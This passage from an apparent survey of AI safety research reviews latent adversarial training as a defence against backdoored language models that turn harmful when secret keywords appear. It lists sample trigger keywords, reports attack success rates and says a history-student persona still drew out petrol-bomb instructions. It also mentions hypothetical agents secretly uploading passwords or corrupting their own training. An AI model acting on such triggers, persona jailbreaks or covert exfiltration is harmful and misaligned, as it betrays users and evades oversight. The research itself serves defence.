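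Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained against attacks aimed at a particular kind of bad answer. Let f turn a prompt x into internal states and g turn those states into an answer. Let y be a good answer and ỹ a bad one. The attack looks for a change δ within an L2 budget that makes the bad answer more likely, and the training then makes the good answer more likely under the same change:

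attack: min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

training: min over θ of the average of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

They tested this on five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. The comparison method was preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. Neither method used the keyword. A reward model graded the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The results for four of the models were:

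| Keyword | Keyword present: original model | Keyword present: preference training | Keyword present: latent attacks added | Keyword absent: latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

When the keyword was present, latent attacks improved every score far more than preference training alone did. On the fifth model, preference training alone strengthened the planted behavior and left the score at −12.7. With latent attacks and another team's guesses at the keyword, the score reached 2.4. Performance on general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

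The evidence doesn't fully support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. After the training, the keywords still lowered the scores by one to four points. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none came from the *Sleeper Agents* study. The researchers also knew roughly what the planted behavior was, since they trained against examples of harmful text. A company that doesn't suspect its coding agent of uploading passwords wouldn't have examples of that behavior to train against.

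Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) avoided that requirement in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* by letting the adversary push the model away from the correct answer in any direction. They used the method to remove planted behaviors without examples that trigger them, and to defend against types of attack that were not used in training.

Sheshadri and colleagues' approach also transferred to attacks made through prompts. They compared two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, one with ordinary refusal training and one also trained against attacks on its internal states and word representations. An optimized string of tokens succeeded 3.9% of the time against the first version and 0.9% against the second. Attacks that began the model's answer for it succeeded 13.5% of the time against the first and 6.8% against the second. The second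 version scored 61.3% on general knowledge, compared with 63.9% for the first. By posing as a history student, the researchers could still get the second version to give instructions for making a petrol bomb.

### When average behavior may be enough

This effort may be unnecessary where no single failure does much harm. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if only a system's average behavior over a long period matters, and that period is much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The developer then doesn't need to foresee a trigger. If the model starts to misbehave when the year 2024 arrives, the developer can train it on the new inputs before it does much harm in total.

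Christiano's formal goal is for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, to grow no faster than

ρk√T.

Here ρ is the most that any one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions made before new data can affect the model, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, then, ignoring constant factors, the average loss per decision is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. Mathematicians can prove such limits for simpler models, but for neural networks Christiano has only an informal argument.

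A reader commenting on the post argues that current techniques have largely solved this version of the problem. But the argument covers only failures that the developer notices and can correct. Someone with a secret phrase may use it once without leaving any sign of failure, and a single upload of passwords may be too harmful to treat as one small loss among millions. Christiano presents the low-stakes case as a part of the alignment problem to work on first, and explicitly assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. He also warns that serious harm could build up through thousands of small decisions that people don't understand.
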